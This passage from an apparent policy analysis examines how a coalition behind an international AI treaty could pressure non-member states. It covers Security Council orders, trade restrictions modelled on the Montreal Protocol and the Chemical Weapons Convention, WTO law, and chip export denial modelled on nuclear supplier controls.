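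The order applied to India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It did not make them parties to the treaty or require them to give up their own weapons, but it did require them to stop private traffickers. Trafficking was a real problem, as the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had confessed less than three months earlier to passing nuclear technology to other countries. By mid-2005 both Pakistan and India had passed new control laws, although the United States had also been pressing Pakistan to act.

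Some governments called this legislation without consent. India, then outside the Council, said it would not accept obligations from treaties it had not joined. Pakistan, then an elected member, argued that the Council had no right to legislate for the world, but voted for the resolution, which passed unanimously. Critics argue that states gave the Council power to deal with particular crises, and that fifteen governments should not write permanent laws for the rest. Supporters can answer that Article 39 does not limit the Council to threats from a single country. The objection has lost much of its practical force, since most states have cooperated and the Council has extended the oversight committee's mandate until 2032.

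The five permanent members also made sure that Resolution 1540 was acceptable to them. The United States circulated a draft among the five in December 2003, and they debated it for months before the elected members joined in, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*. Datan's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005) describes how it became a code of conduct that the five could agree on. The resolution places no limit on their own arsenals. An AI order negotiated in the same way might restrict every country except those with the most capable systems.

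A coalition that copied the resolution would also need to change the definition of a non-state actor, which covers a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. A terrorist group that trains a model to design a pathogen would fit that definition, but a company with a government licence to build superintelligence, the kind of project the coalition fears most, might not.

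More than 180 states have sent the committee at least one report. Its reviews, most recently in 2022, have found progress but large remaining gaps in compliance, especially in controls on biological materials. The committee relies heavily on what governments tell it, and it can more easily record whether a law exists than whether it works. It does not impose sanctions on states that fall short. If a similar committee oversaw AI, a government might satisfy it by passing a licensing law and then approve every application.

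### North Korea and the end of the expert panel

The Council has gone much further against North Korea, whose disputed exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not affect its duties under the Charter. North Korea held its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons and imposed sanctions. By the end of 2017, the Council had banned the country's main exports, including coal and textiles, and capped its oil imports. China and Russia voted for all of these measures.

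North Korea nonetheless carried out five more nuclear tests and kept its weapons. Smuggling weakened the sanctions, which probably still made the programme slower and more expensive, though nobody can measure by how much. Trade sanctions might stop an AI project more easily if it depended on a steady supply of foreign chips, but they would have much less effect if the chips had already arrived.

The permanent members then stopped agreeing. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that investigated violations. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel had been looking into reports that North Korea was sending arms to Russia. Its mandate ended on 30 April. In October eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own monitoring team, which publishes reports but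 has no authority from the UN.

The sanctions remain in force because lifting them would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The panel was easier to end because its mandate had to be renewed every year. An AI coalition would therefore want a resolution that lets inspectors keep working until the Council votes to stop them, though a permanent member might refuse to support it without an expiry date.

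### The disputed return of sanctions on Iran

With Iran, the Council tried to prevent a future veto from blocking sanctions. In 2015, Resolution 2231 endorsed a nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries and lifted the Council's earlier sanctions, but it included a procedure known as snapback. If a country taking part in the deal notified the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to prevent their return.

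France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure on 28 August 2025, about two months after Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. On 19 September, only four Council members voted for a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, only four voted for a Chinese and Russian proposal to delay the sanctions' return. The sanctions came back at the end of the month.

Iran, China and Russia rejected this, arguing that the three European countries had broken the deal themselves and had not followed its dispute procedure. In October they declared that Resolution 2231 had expired. The Europeans and the United States maintain that the sanctions bind every UN member. No court has settled the matter. China and Russia, both permanent members of the Council, consider the sanctions void and have little reason to enforce them. Although snapback can restore sanctions despite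 a veto, it cannot make China stop buying Iranian oil.

### What the Council has discussed on AI

At the Council's open debate on AI in September 2025, the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Poland wanted the Council to lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict. Security Council Report notes that Morocco suggested an approach similar to Resolution 1540 for AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. Morocco's suggestion comes closest to a proposal for binding orders, but it would not limit what governments build. Russia doubted that AI as a general subject was within the Council's mandate, and Brazil had warned in 2023 against treating AI too much as a security issue.

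Four members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement on AI that December. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* points out that the statement took no position on how to govern AI.

The Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI, including loss of human control, on 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France, which called the meeting, justified the Council's role by citing AI's ability to spread expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks. This argument could support an Article 39 finding, but the center's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) calls the link between AI and that article "underdeveloped".

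The scientist Yoshua Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, 2026, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Russia's representative said each state should decide on its own controls, Xinhua's Chinese service reported. Because two permanent members took these positions, a binding cap on training had little chance of passing.

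At another open debate on 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and to work towards a framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The Council can agree on narrower subjects. In December it adopted a resolution on protecting hospitals in war zones, its first on the humanitarian effects of emerging warfare technology (Massoud, *UN adopts resolution to protect hospitals in war zones*, 2026). The United States and Russia abstained, which let it pass.

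### An AI resolution, step by step

Suppose that state C, outside an AI treaty, is preparing a training run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft. The treaty's parties fear that C will lose control of the result. They could proceed as follows:

1. A party brings the matter to the Council. Placing it on the agenda is a procedural decision, which needs nine votes and which no permanent member can veto.
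2. The Council finds under Article 39 that the project is a threat to the peace. This step and the later ones are open to a veto.
3. It calls on C under Article 40 to pause while experts examine the project. If it wants to leave no doubt that C must obey, it "decides" that C shall suspend the run, because words such as "urges" normally only recommend.
4. It sets up a committee and a panel of experts to check what C does.
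5. If C refuses, the Council uses Article 41 to order every UN member to stop supplying C with chips and cloud computing, and to freeze the developer's assets.

If these measures failed, Article 42 would allow the Council to authorize force.

The Council could take steps 2 to 5 in a single resolution. It acted within days of a North Korean nuclear test, but foreign seismic stations had detected the explosion. A training run produces no such signal, and members could argue for months about whether C's project was dangerous. If C already had its chips and the run took three months, a ban on new sales might come too late. The coalition would do better to seek an order before C had built its data center.

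Most of all, the outcome would depend on who C was:

| State C | Can the Council act? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent member | Only if C chooses not to veto | No order or sanctions |
| An ally of a permanent member | Only if its ally allows it | A veto, or a weaker resolution that the ally may stop enforcing |
| Neither | Yes, with nine votes and no veto | An order, then sanctions if C refuses |

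If C were the United States or China, it could veto a Council order. The parties could then turn to the General Assembly, which meets to debate each veto but can only recommend that states act. The Council would therefore be least useful against the two governments whose projects matter most. It could still help them restrain everyone else if they first agreed with each other, as the five permanent members did over Resolution 1540.

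An ally with a veto would not always protect a state from the Council. China supported sanctions on North Korea for more than a decade, and it might do the same if a friendly government's AI project threatened China too. Even a state without such an ally could avoid an order, because a resolution fails if seven of the fifteen members decline to vote for it. Developing countries told the Council in 2025 that they feared being left behind on AI, according to the Stimson Center, and some might refuse to punish a state for trying to catch up.

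A snapback clause could prevent a permanent member from using its veto to protect an ally from sanctions. The Council could decide in advance that sanctions would apply to any state that started a prohibited training run, 30 days after a complaint, unless the Council voted to stop them. But every permanent member would have to accept the clause before knowing which state would be accused, and the United States and China would probably demand exemptions for themselves.

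## Trade restrictions on non-parties and benefits for members

Members of an AI treaty can agree to buy less from non-parties or sell less to them without any outsider's consent, so a veto in the Security Council does not stop them. They can also reserve benefits, such as shared computing, for states that join. In the decision rule described earlier, trade restrictions raise S, the penalty for staying out, and benefits raise M, the value of membership.

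The best-known precedent is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, and halons, used to put out fires. These chemicals do the same damage wherever a country releases them, so each country had a reason to leave the cuts to others.

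### Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol

Article 4 requires parties to restrict trade with states outside the treaty. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by an organization of mostly wealthy countries, describes how the restrictions spread from the chemicals to the goods that contained them:

| What is traded | Rule for trade with non-parties |
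|---|---|
| The main CFCs and halons | Import ban from January 1990, export ban from January 1993 |
| Carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and other CFCs | Import and export ban from August 1993 |
| Listed products containing the main CFCs or halons, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners | Import ban within a year of May 1992 |
| Products made with these chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics | No ban, because the parties decided in 1993 that it was not feasible |
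| Technology for making or using the chemicals | Parties discourage exports and give no new subsidies for them |

At first only developing countries had to stop exporting to non-parties, but later amendments extended the ban to every party. The protocol also calculates a party's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 parties could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-party therefore had to report consumption of 100 tonnes, not 70. This gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join.

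A state could avoid the bans without joining. Paragraph 8 of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* lets parties trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the protocol's controls and has submitted data to show it. The parties gave Colombia this exemption from the start of 1993, while it was still completing its accession, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B*. Under paragraph 9, a state that has joined the protocol but has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical.

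Both paragraphs would suit an AI treaty. A government that disliked the treaty's institutions could keep its market access by staying below the compute cap and letting inspectors confirm it. A member that refused to accept a later, lower cap could lose some market access even though it had not withdrawn from the treaty.

### How much of the success was due to trade

Few developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol in its first years. According to DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users among them that had joined by the time of the London negotiations, which ended in 1990. By 1997 the protocol had 163 parties, and the 24 states still outside had a combined population of about 120 million. The Ozone Secretariat now counts 198 parties, including every UN member state.

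South Korea provides the best evidence that the trade measures mattered. Its own production of the controlled chemicals rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of switching to other chemicals were much higher than the aid it could expect. But it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the protocol threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992. In 1993, the parties gave up on banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, so they could not have carried out part of the threat that worked on South Korea.

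Trade measures did not persuade China or India. DeSombre explains that the bans would push a country to join if it needed to buy the chemicals, but not if it could make them. Countries that could make them might have formed their own trading bloc, which would have given other developing countries an alternative to joining. China and India made clear that they would join only if richer countries paid. In London, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of complying with the protocol. They set its budget at $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million in case China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. The budget for 1994 to 1999 was $1.05 billion.

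Cheap substitutes also helped. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within about five years if it had the right incentives. American companies already faced restrictions at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. The American companies developing substitutes also stood to gain customers abroad. Some electronics makers saved money by redesigning their products so they no longer needed cleaning with CFCs.

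The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of these causes, but it suggests that the fund first brought in China and India, and that the trade bans then made joining in the interest of almost every other country. Each new member made the bans more costly for the states still outside. A country that exports to ten partners may find other buyers among the remaining eight if two of them ban its goods, but if nine do, it has only one partner left to sell to.

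Later evidence is suggestive but no more conclusive. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries that liberalized trade ratified the protocol's amendments faster, though such countries may differ from others in many ways. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers HFCs, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Its ban on trade with non-parties does not start until 2033, and then only if at least seventy parties have ratified, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). In August 2026, Madagascar became the 174th country to ratify, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). Governments may have ratified early because they expected the ban, or the ban may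 have made little difference.

An AI treaty could not copy an important part of the bargain, the ten extra years developing countries had to meet the protocol's limits. Their use of the chemicals could grow during that time. Between 1986 and 1994, China's consumption of the main CFCs and halons nearly doubled and India's nearly tripled. The ozone layer could withstand this because both countries started with low consumption per person. If a single training run could be disastrous, ten years of permitted training would defeat an AI treaty's purpose.

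### Limits on the chemical trade

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also restricts trade with non-parties. It faced a problem that AI shares, because many of the chemicals needed to make weapons have ordinary commercial uses. It divides them into three lists, or schedules:

| Schedule | Example | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1: weapons and chemicals with few peaceful uses | Sarin, a nerve agent | Banned |
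| 2: dangerous chemicals with some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | Banned since April 2000 |
| 3: chemicals that industry uses in large quantities | Phosgene, a poison gas that is also used to make plastics | Exporters need a certificate from the buyer's government |

In a Schedule 3 certificate, the buyer's government promises that the chemicals are for peaceful purposes and will not be resold, and it identifies the final users. Requiring a certificate is weaker than a ban, but it lets ordinary factories keep getting the materials they need.

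The restrictions influenced at least one large country, the United States. Before the Senate voted on the convention in April 1997, the American chemical industry's main association warned that staying out could cost its members as much as $600 million a year in exports. The industry might have opposed the treaty because of its inspections, but it lobbied for it instead. The Senate consented, and the United States ratified four days before the convention took effect. There were other reasons for ratification, including support from military leaders.

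More than 190 states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt and North Korea never signed, and Israel signed but has not ratified. Syria stayed out for sixteen years despite the trade limits and joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. The limits thus influenced governments that cared about their chemical exports, but had much less effect on a government that wanted the weapons.

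A similar system for AI could ban trade in the most capable models trained outside the treaty, while allowing ordinary translation or accounting software with a certificate. Certification would be harder for AI because inspectors cannot yet test a model and be confident that it is safe, as they can test a drum of phosgene to confirm what it contains. The government of the country where the model was trained might not know whether it is safe either.

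### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed using trade to stop free-riding on climate policy. Members of his club would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and each decide how to impose it, for example with a tax. They would charge a uniform tariff of a few percent on all imports from countries outside the club. The tariff would apply to shirts as well as steel because it is meant to make non-membership expensive, not to correct for the carbon in each product.

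A small tariff can be a credible threat because a large importer may gain from imposing it. Foreign sellers often cut their prices to keep their customers, so they bear part of the tax, while the importing government collects all the revenue. Many sanctions, by contrast, hurt the countries that impose them.

Barrett's model of ten identical states, in which no coalition larger than three was stable, can be extended to show how a penalty works. In that model, the gain from leaving a coalition of k members is (k − 1)(k − 3)/2. Suppose each of the k − 1 remaining members imposes a penalty of t on the state that left, at no cost to itself. The total penalty is t(k − 1), so a member stays if

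t ≥ (k − 3)/2

The largest stable coalition therefore has 3 + 2t members. With no penalty, the limit is three, as before. A penalty of 1 from each member raises it to five, and a penalty of 2 raises it to seven. With a penalty of 3.5, all ten states stay.

Nordhaus estimated the effect with a numerical model of 15 regions and tariffs of up to 10 percent. Without a tariff, he found no stable club that did more than minimal abatement. With a tariff, participation depended on how much the club demanded of its members:

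| Minimum carbon price per ton | Result in Nordhaus's model |
|---|---|
| $12.50 | A tariff of about 1 percent brings in every region |
| $50 | A tariff of about 5 percent secures most of the possible gains |
| $100 | Even a 10 percent tariff falls well short of full participation |

This pattern is discouraging for a strict AI treaty, because a government that expects large profits from frontier AI, or fears that a rival will build it first, would give up much more by joining than a country that accepts a modest carbon price. A tariff of a few percent might persuade such a government to publish safety tests, but probably not to stop training.

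Economists have since questioned how reliable the club would be. Barrett and Dannenberg's *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2018) points out that Nordhaus's own results range from full cooperation to no benefit at all, depending on the tariff and the damage carbon does. Their later paper, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (2022), uses simple theory and an experiment to examine what happens when each country decides for itself whether to link trade to climate policy. It finds that, at best, the countries face a coordination game, in which each wants to do what the others do, and they cannot count on reaching the better outcome. If few countries impose the tariff, staying out costs little and the club fails.

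The Kigali Amendment's trade ban takes effect only after seventy ratifications, so no country has to give up trade as part of a small and ineffective group. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold, but it should probably be based on members' share of trade or AI spending rather than the number of countries, since seventy small economies could not put much pressure on a large one.

Nordhaus also assumed that countries outside the club would not retaliate. He wanted governments to change world trade law to permit the tariff and prohibit retaliation. That change would require the agreement of many countries that might have to pay the tariff.

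### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of conditional trade to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for how governments oversee AI. It would certify whole jurisdictions, not individual companies or models. The scheme would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards, for example on licensing developers and making them liable for harm.
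2. The organization examines whether a state's laws and regulators meet the standards, and certifies the state if they do.
3. Participating states ban imports of goods from uncertified jurisdictions if AI is embodied anywhere in the goods' supply chains.
4. They may also restrict exports of specialized chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

The organization could make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. A certified state that kept buying from an uncertified one would then risk losing its own certificate, so the pressure would spread from one trading partner to the next.

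Trager and colleagues borrow from existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee air safety, and countries can refuse flights by airlines from states with poor oversight. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks are then more cautious with clients from those countries, and many listed governments have changed their laws to get off the lists, although they never joined a treaty that required it.

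The comparison with aviation also points to a weakness. Inspectors know a good deal about what makes an aircraft safe, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that researchers still consider the testing of AI models an immature science. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot certify a system as safe. The organization could therefore confirm that a state had a licensing law and a competent regulator, but not that the models the regulator approved were harmless.

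Scholefield and colleagues list the compute thresholds in several proposed agreements, which range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's draft prohibits training at 10^24, while Trager and colleagues suggest that oversight begin there. Their scheme would require much less of a country, so smaller trade losses might be enough to persuade it to join. But the scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could obtain a certificate for its companies while its army trained a larger model in secret.

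The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes harsher measures. Under its plan, members would ban imports of AI services developed in non-party countries and restrict the inputs and raw materials that non-parties need for their own AI industries. If a country with many advanced chips still refused to join, members would add broader sanctions and visa bans. The team expects these measures to work because most such countries depend heavily on the United States, China or both for trade and technology.

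That reasoning holds only if both the United States and China are members. If the United States led a coalition without China, a country under pressure could sell its AI services to Chinese customers and buy Chinese goods in return. Such trade would form the separate trading bloc that DeSombre described, and the bloc would be far larger than any that CFC producers could have formed.

### What members would offer

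The most valuable benefit in the MIRI plan is access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. A member without large data centers could, for example, use the clusters under supervision to search for drugs or forecast floods. Poorer members would also receive technical help, and richer ones would share the cost of monitoring. The United States and China would do much of the monitoring in the early years, so that small countries could join later at lower cost.

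A benefit that only members receive counteracts the incentive to free-ride. Every country enjoys the safety that a treaty provides, but only members can use the cluster. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares such benefits with penalties in a model of climate cooperation. In the model, members gain from shared technology, investment and lower tariffs, and they gain more as the coalition grows. If worldwide membership would raise a country's benefits from production by 10 percent, a coalition that accounts for 40 percent of those benefits worldwide raises them by 4 percent for each member.

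In the model, benefits and penalties sustained coalitions of similar size. Benefits left countries better off overall, while penalties cut emissions more. Cai and colleagues also included a possible climate catastrophe. As the catastrophe drew nearer, countries became more careful, but free-riding also became more attractive, and the coalition shrank in their simulations. An AI treaty therefore cannot rely on fear of disaster to hold its members.

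The Montreal Protocol's fund offers two practical lessons. Rich and developing countries each have seven seats on its executive committee, and any vote needs support from both groups, so neither can dictate who gets the money. The committee also refused to pay for closing or converting CFC plants built after August 1995, because otherwise a government might build one just to be paid for closing it. An AI fund that compensated countries for shutting down data centers would need a similar cutoff date, announced before construction began.

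It would also be hard to decide how much to pay. Governments could estimate the cost of replacing a CFC refrigerator factory, but they disagree enormously about the value of frontier AI. A fund could reasonably pay for inspectors, secure buildings and training for regulators, but it could not compensate a government for giving up what that government believed would be a decisive military advantage.

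Sharing technology also carries risks. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. Access to shared computing is easier to revoke, because the machines can stay in another member's territory and the host can cut off a user. But a government that withdraws from the coalition keeps the skills its engineers gained by training on the shared clusters.

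These benefits would appeal most to countries that could not build frontier AI anyway. A state with its own large data centers has much less use for computing time in someone else's. Membership of the less capable countries is still valuable, because it leaves fewer places to hide a banned project and fewer markets where a holdout could sell.

### AI services and free models

Customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerators at the border, but smugglers still traded an estimated 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in the 1990s, according to a figure cited by the OECD. New CFCs were hard to tell apart from recycled ones, which were legal. An AI service does not pass through customs, so a user in a member state can send questions to a data center in a non-party country and hide the connection with a virtual private network.

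Members could still make the service hard to sell by ordering app stores to remove it, banks to refuse payments to the provider, and companies not to use it in their products. Large companies would probably comply, because they have more to lose from a fine than they would gain from a slightly better model. Similarly, according to DeSombre, large industrial users mostly avoided black-market CFCs, partly because they worried about the chemicals' legality and quality. Individuals would evade the rules more often, but the provider would still lose most of its income from member states.

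Trager and colleagues' ban on goods with AI anywhere in their supply chains would be much harder to enforce. In 1993 the Montreal Protocol's experts found that a circuit board cleaned with CFCs might carry no detectable trace of them. Similarly, a car designed with the help of a foreign AI model, or a program that the model partly wrote, may show no sign of the model's use. Members would have to rely on companies' records or treat all advanced goods from an uncertified country as suspect. The second option would put more pressure on the country but also come closer to a general trade embargo.

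Trade restrictions are less effective against models that anyone can download. Once a developer in a non-party country publishes a model, people in member states can copy it and run it on their own computers. A member could forbid companies to use it, but the developer would lose little money because it does not charge for the model. If the developer earns money from related services, members could block those. But if it published the model to gain influence or attract talent, trade restrictions would have almost no effect on its decision to train the next one.

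### Large markets and retaliation

A non-party with a large home market can do without many foreign customers. If an AI company earns 90 percent of its revenue at home, a complete ban on its exports costs it only a tenth of its revenue, and its government can make up the difference. A military project needs no customers. Tariffs on the country's other exports would hurt it more, but would also affect many more businesses and consumers in the member states.

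Members may then start making exceptions. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, notes that the Basel Convention on hazardous waste also restricts trade with non-parties. Its restrictions are looser than the Montreal Protocol's because members may trade with an outsider under a separate agreement that meets certain standards. The United States signed the convention in 1990 but never ratified it, and has used such agreements to keep trading waste with several parties. A large country can therefore stay out and keep much of the trade that membership was supposed to secure.

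A state outside the treaty can also retaliate against trade restrictions. In 2012 the European Union began to charge airlines, including foreign ones, for the carbon emissions of flights to and from its airports. China forbade its airlines to take part and, according to Airbus, held up orders for the company's aircraft. The United States passed a law allowing its government to keep American airlines out of the scheme. The EU suspended the charge for flights to and from countries outside Europe before the end of the year, even though no large airline could abandon the European market.

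An AI coalition could face worse retaliation. In April 2025 China answered new American tariffs with its own tariffs and export controls on several rare earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. If China stayed outside an AI treaty, it could do the same to the treaty's members. If the United States stayed out, it could threaten to cut members off from its software, financial system or military protection. Many governments would consider such retaliation more dangerous than letting in a foreign chatbot.

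Retaliation would also divide the members, because the outsider could aim it at one or two of them and offer the others better terms. A treaty could require members to compensate each other for losses from retaliation. Without this requirement, each member has a reason to let the others enforce the restrictions first.

### World trade law

Most countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which limits how members may treat one another's goods. Article I of its main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), requires a member to give every other member's products the best treatment it gives to similar products from any country. Article XI prohibits most import and export bans. A ban on AI hardware from one WTO member, or a tariff only on goods from countries outside an AI treaty, would on its face breach these rules.

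The AI treaty could not remove the problem by declaring that it took priority over WTO rules. Its parties could give up their WTO rights against one another, but under the consent rule, a WTO member that did not join the treaty would keep its rights and could still demand fair treatment under the trade agreement.

Article XX of GATT allows exceptions for measures that are "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", or that relate to conserving exhaustible natural resources. A country must not apply these measures in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that is a disguised restriction on trade.

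The United States, for example, banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape from their nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, accepted that the ban concerned natural resources but ruled against the way the United States had applied it. American officials had insisted that other countries adopt essentially the same rules as their own, and had negotiated seriously with only some of those countries. The United States then began to accept programmes that were comparably effective and tried to negotiate with the countries it had neglected. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

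For AI, this favours restrictions based on what a country does rather than whether it has joined. Suppose states C and D are both outside the treaty. C trains models far above the cap, while D has trained none and lets inspectors see its data centers. A trade ban on both would be hard to defend in D's case, but an exemption like Colombia's would remove that objection. The coalition would also need to show that its members obeyed the same limits and that it had offered C serious talks.

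It would still have to prove that the ban was necessary. Blocking imports of C's AI services would reduce the money available for dangerous training, but C could reply that this link was speculative and that the services themselves harmed nobody. The uniform tariff that makes Nordhaus's club simple and effective would be the hardest measure to justify under Article XX, because a tax on C's shoes has no direct connection with the risk from its AI models.

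Article XXI contains a separate security exception, which allows a country to take action that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain situations, such as a war or "other emergency in international relations". It also covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security, so an order from the Security Council would solve much of the legal problem. Without one, the coalition would have to argue that C's project had created an emergency. In a 2019 case about Russia's limits on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine, a WTO panel decided that panels can review whether an emergency exists. In 2022 another panel rejected the American argument that worldwide overcapacity in steel and aluminium was such an emergency. The United States maintains that each country decides such questions for itself.

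Online AI services probably fall under a different agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services. It also requires equal treatment of other members and has similar exceptions, but each country promises market access only in the sectors it has listed. A government that made no promise about the relevant services has more freedom to restrict them, though it can't single out one country unless an exception allows it. The EU uses that freedom differently in its AI Act, which sets the same conditions for domestic and foreign providers.

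WTO members can also agree to waive the rules. Since 2003 they have done so for the Kimberley Process, whose participants trade rough diamonds only with one another to keep rebel groups from funding wars with diamond sales. If members cannot reach consensus, a waiver needs the support of three-quarters of them. A broad AI coalition might obtain one, but a coalition of fifty states would need many votes from outside.

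No government has brought a formal trade dispute over the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. By the late 1990s, the few states outside the treaty had little reason to bring a case, and doing so would have meant challenging a treaty that almost every other state supported. An AI treaty would be most exposed to such a dispute in its early years, when it had few members and large states outside it had a strong interest in challenging it.

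Even a successful challenge might not end a ban, because the WTO can only authorize the winner to impose trade restrictions of its own in return. The Appellate Body has not had enough judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a country that loses before a panel can often prevent a final ruling by appealing. A non-party as large as China or the United States would probably not wait for a ruling before retaliating.

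## Withholding chips and computing power from non-parties

A government that can withstand tariffs may still need foreign chips to build frontier AI. Treaty members can refuse to sell it the chips, the machines that make them, and computing time in their own data centers. In the decision rule described earlier, this lowers p, the chance that a state finishes its system. Members again don't need the outsider's consent, because they restrict only their own sales, though the WTO's limits on export bans still apply. Governments have tried the same approach with nuclear technology for half a century.

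### Nuclear exports to states outside the treaty

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article III still affects them because it restricts what parties may supply to them. A party may not supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to any state outside the five recognized nuclear powers unless international inspectors can check that the material stays in peaceful use. This duty binds only the supplier, which accepted it by joining the treaty, so the article is compatible with the consent rule.

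The condition covered the exported material and anything the buyer produced with the exported equipment, but not the buyer's other facilities. A state outside the treaty could open an imported reactor to inspectors and keep them out of a plant it had built next door.

India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, persuaded the main nuclear exporters to coordinate. Seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France was one of the seven, although it did not join the NPT until 1992. An AI coalition could similarly bring a chip-producing country into its export controls before that country was ready to join the treaty.

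The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and it decides by consensus. In 1992 it closed most of the gap in Article III by requiring buyers other than the five nuclear powers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India, Israel and Pakistan refused, which cut them off from most nuclear trade.

In September 2008, under heavy American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its supply ban. India had promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, open fourteen reactors to inspectors and continue its moratorium on testing. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. Supporters could say that inspectors gained access to more of India's reactors than before. But the exemption also suggested that a country with a large enough market could outlast a supply ban, and a large state deciding whether to join an AI treaty might draw the same conclusion.

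### What denial did in India, Pakistan and Israel

The controls came too late to stop Israel. France had supplied Israel's reactor at Dimona and helped build the plant there that extracts plutonium. Most historians think Israel had a usable weapon by 1967, a year before the NPT opened for signature.

Withholding nuclear cooperation hurt India's power stations more than its weapons program. Canada ended its cooperation after India's 1974 nuclear test, and India spent years developing its own version of the Canadian reactor design. India still tested five more nuclear devices in May 1998, while a uranium shortage had left many of its power reactors running at about half capacity by 2008.

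Pakistan tested its own weapons later that month. In 1978, the United States had persuaded France to back out of a contract for a plutonium plant, which delayed that route to a bomb. But A. Q. Khan had already brought designs for uranium centrifuges home from the Netherlands, and his network bought the parts from European companies, often choosing items that were not on any control list. China, which then belonged to neither the NPT nor the suppliers group, reportedly provided a bomb design.

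The controls thus made these programmes slower and more expensive but did not stop any of them. A ten-year delay is still useful if the coalition needs the time for safety research, but less so if a state that finishes late can do as much damage as one that finishes early.

### Whether security guarantees did more

The Washington Free Beacon opinion piece *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that American power did far more than the NPT to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It says most American allies did not build them because they expected the United States to defend them. It counts five nuclear-armed states when the treaty was ratified and four more since. That count is a little unfair to the treaty, because one of the four, Israel, had probably built its weapons before then.

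The cases of South Korea and Taiwan support the argument. In the 1970s the United States made South Korea give up its plan to buy a French plutonium plant by casting doubt on the alliance, and in 1988 it shut down Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme. Both depended too heavily on American protection to risk losing it.

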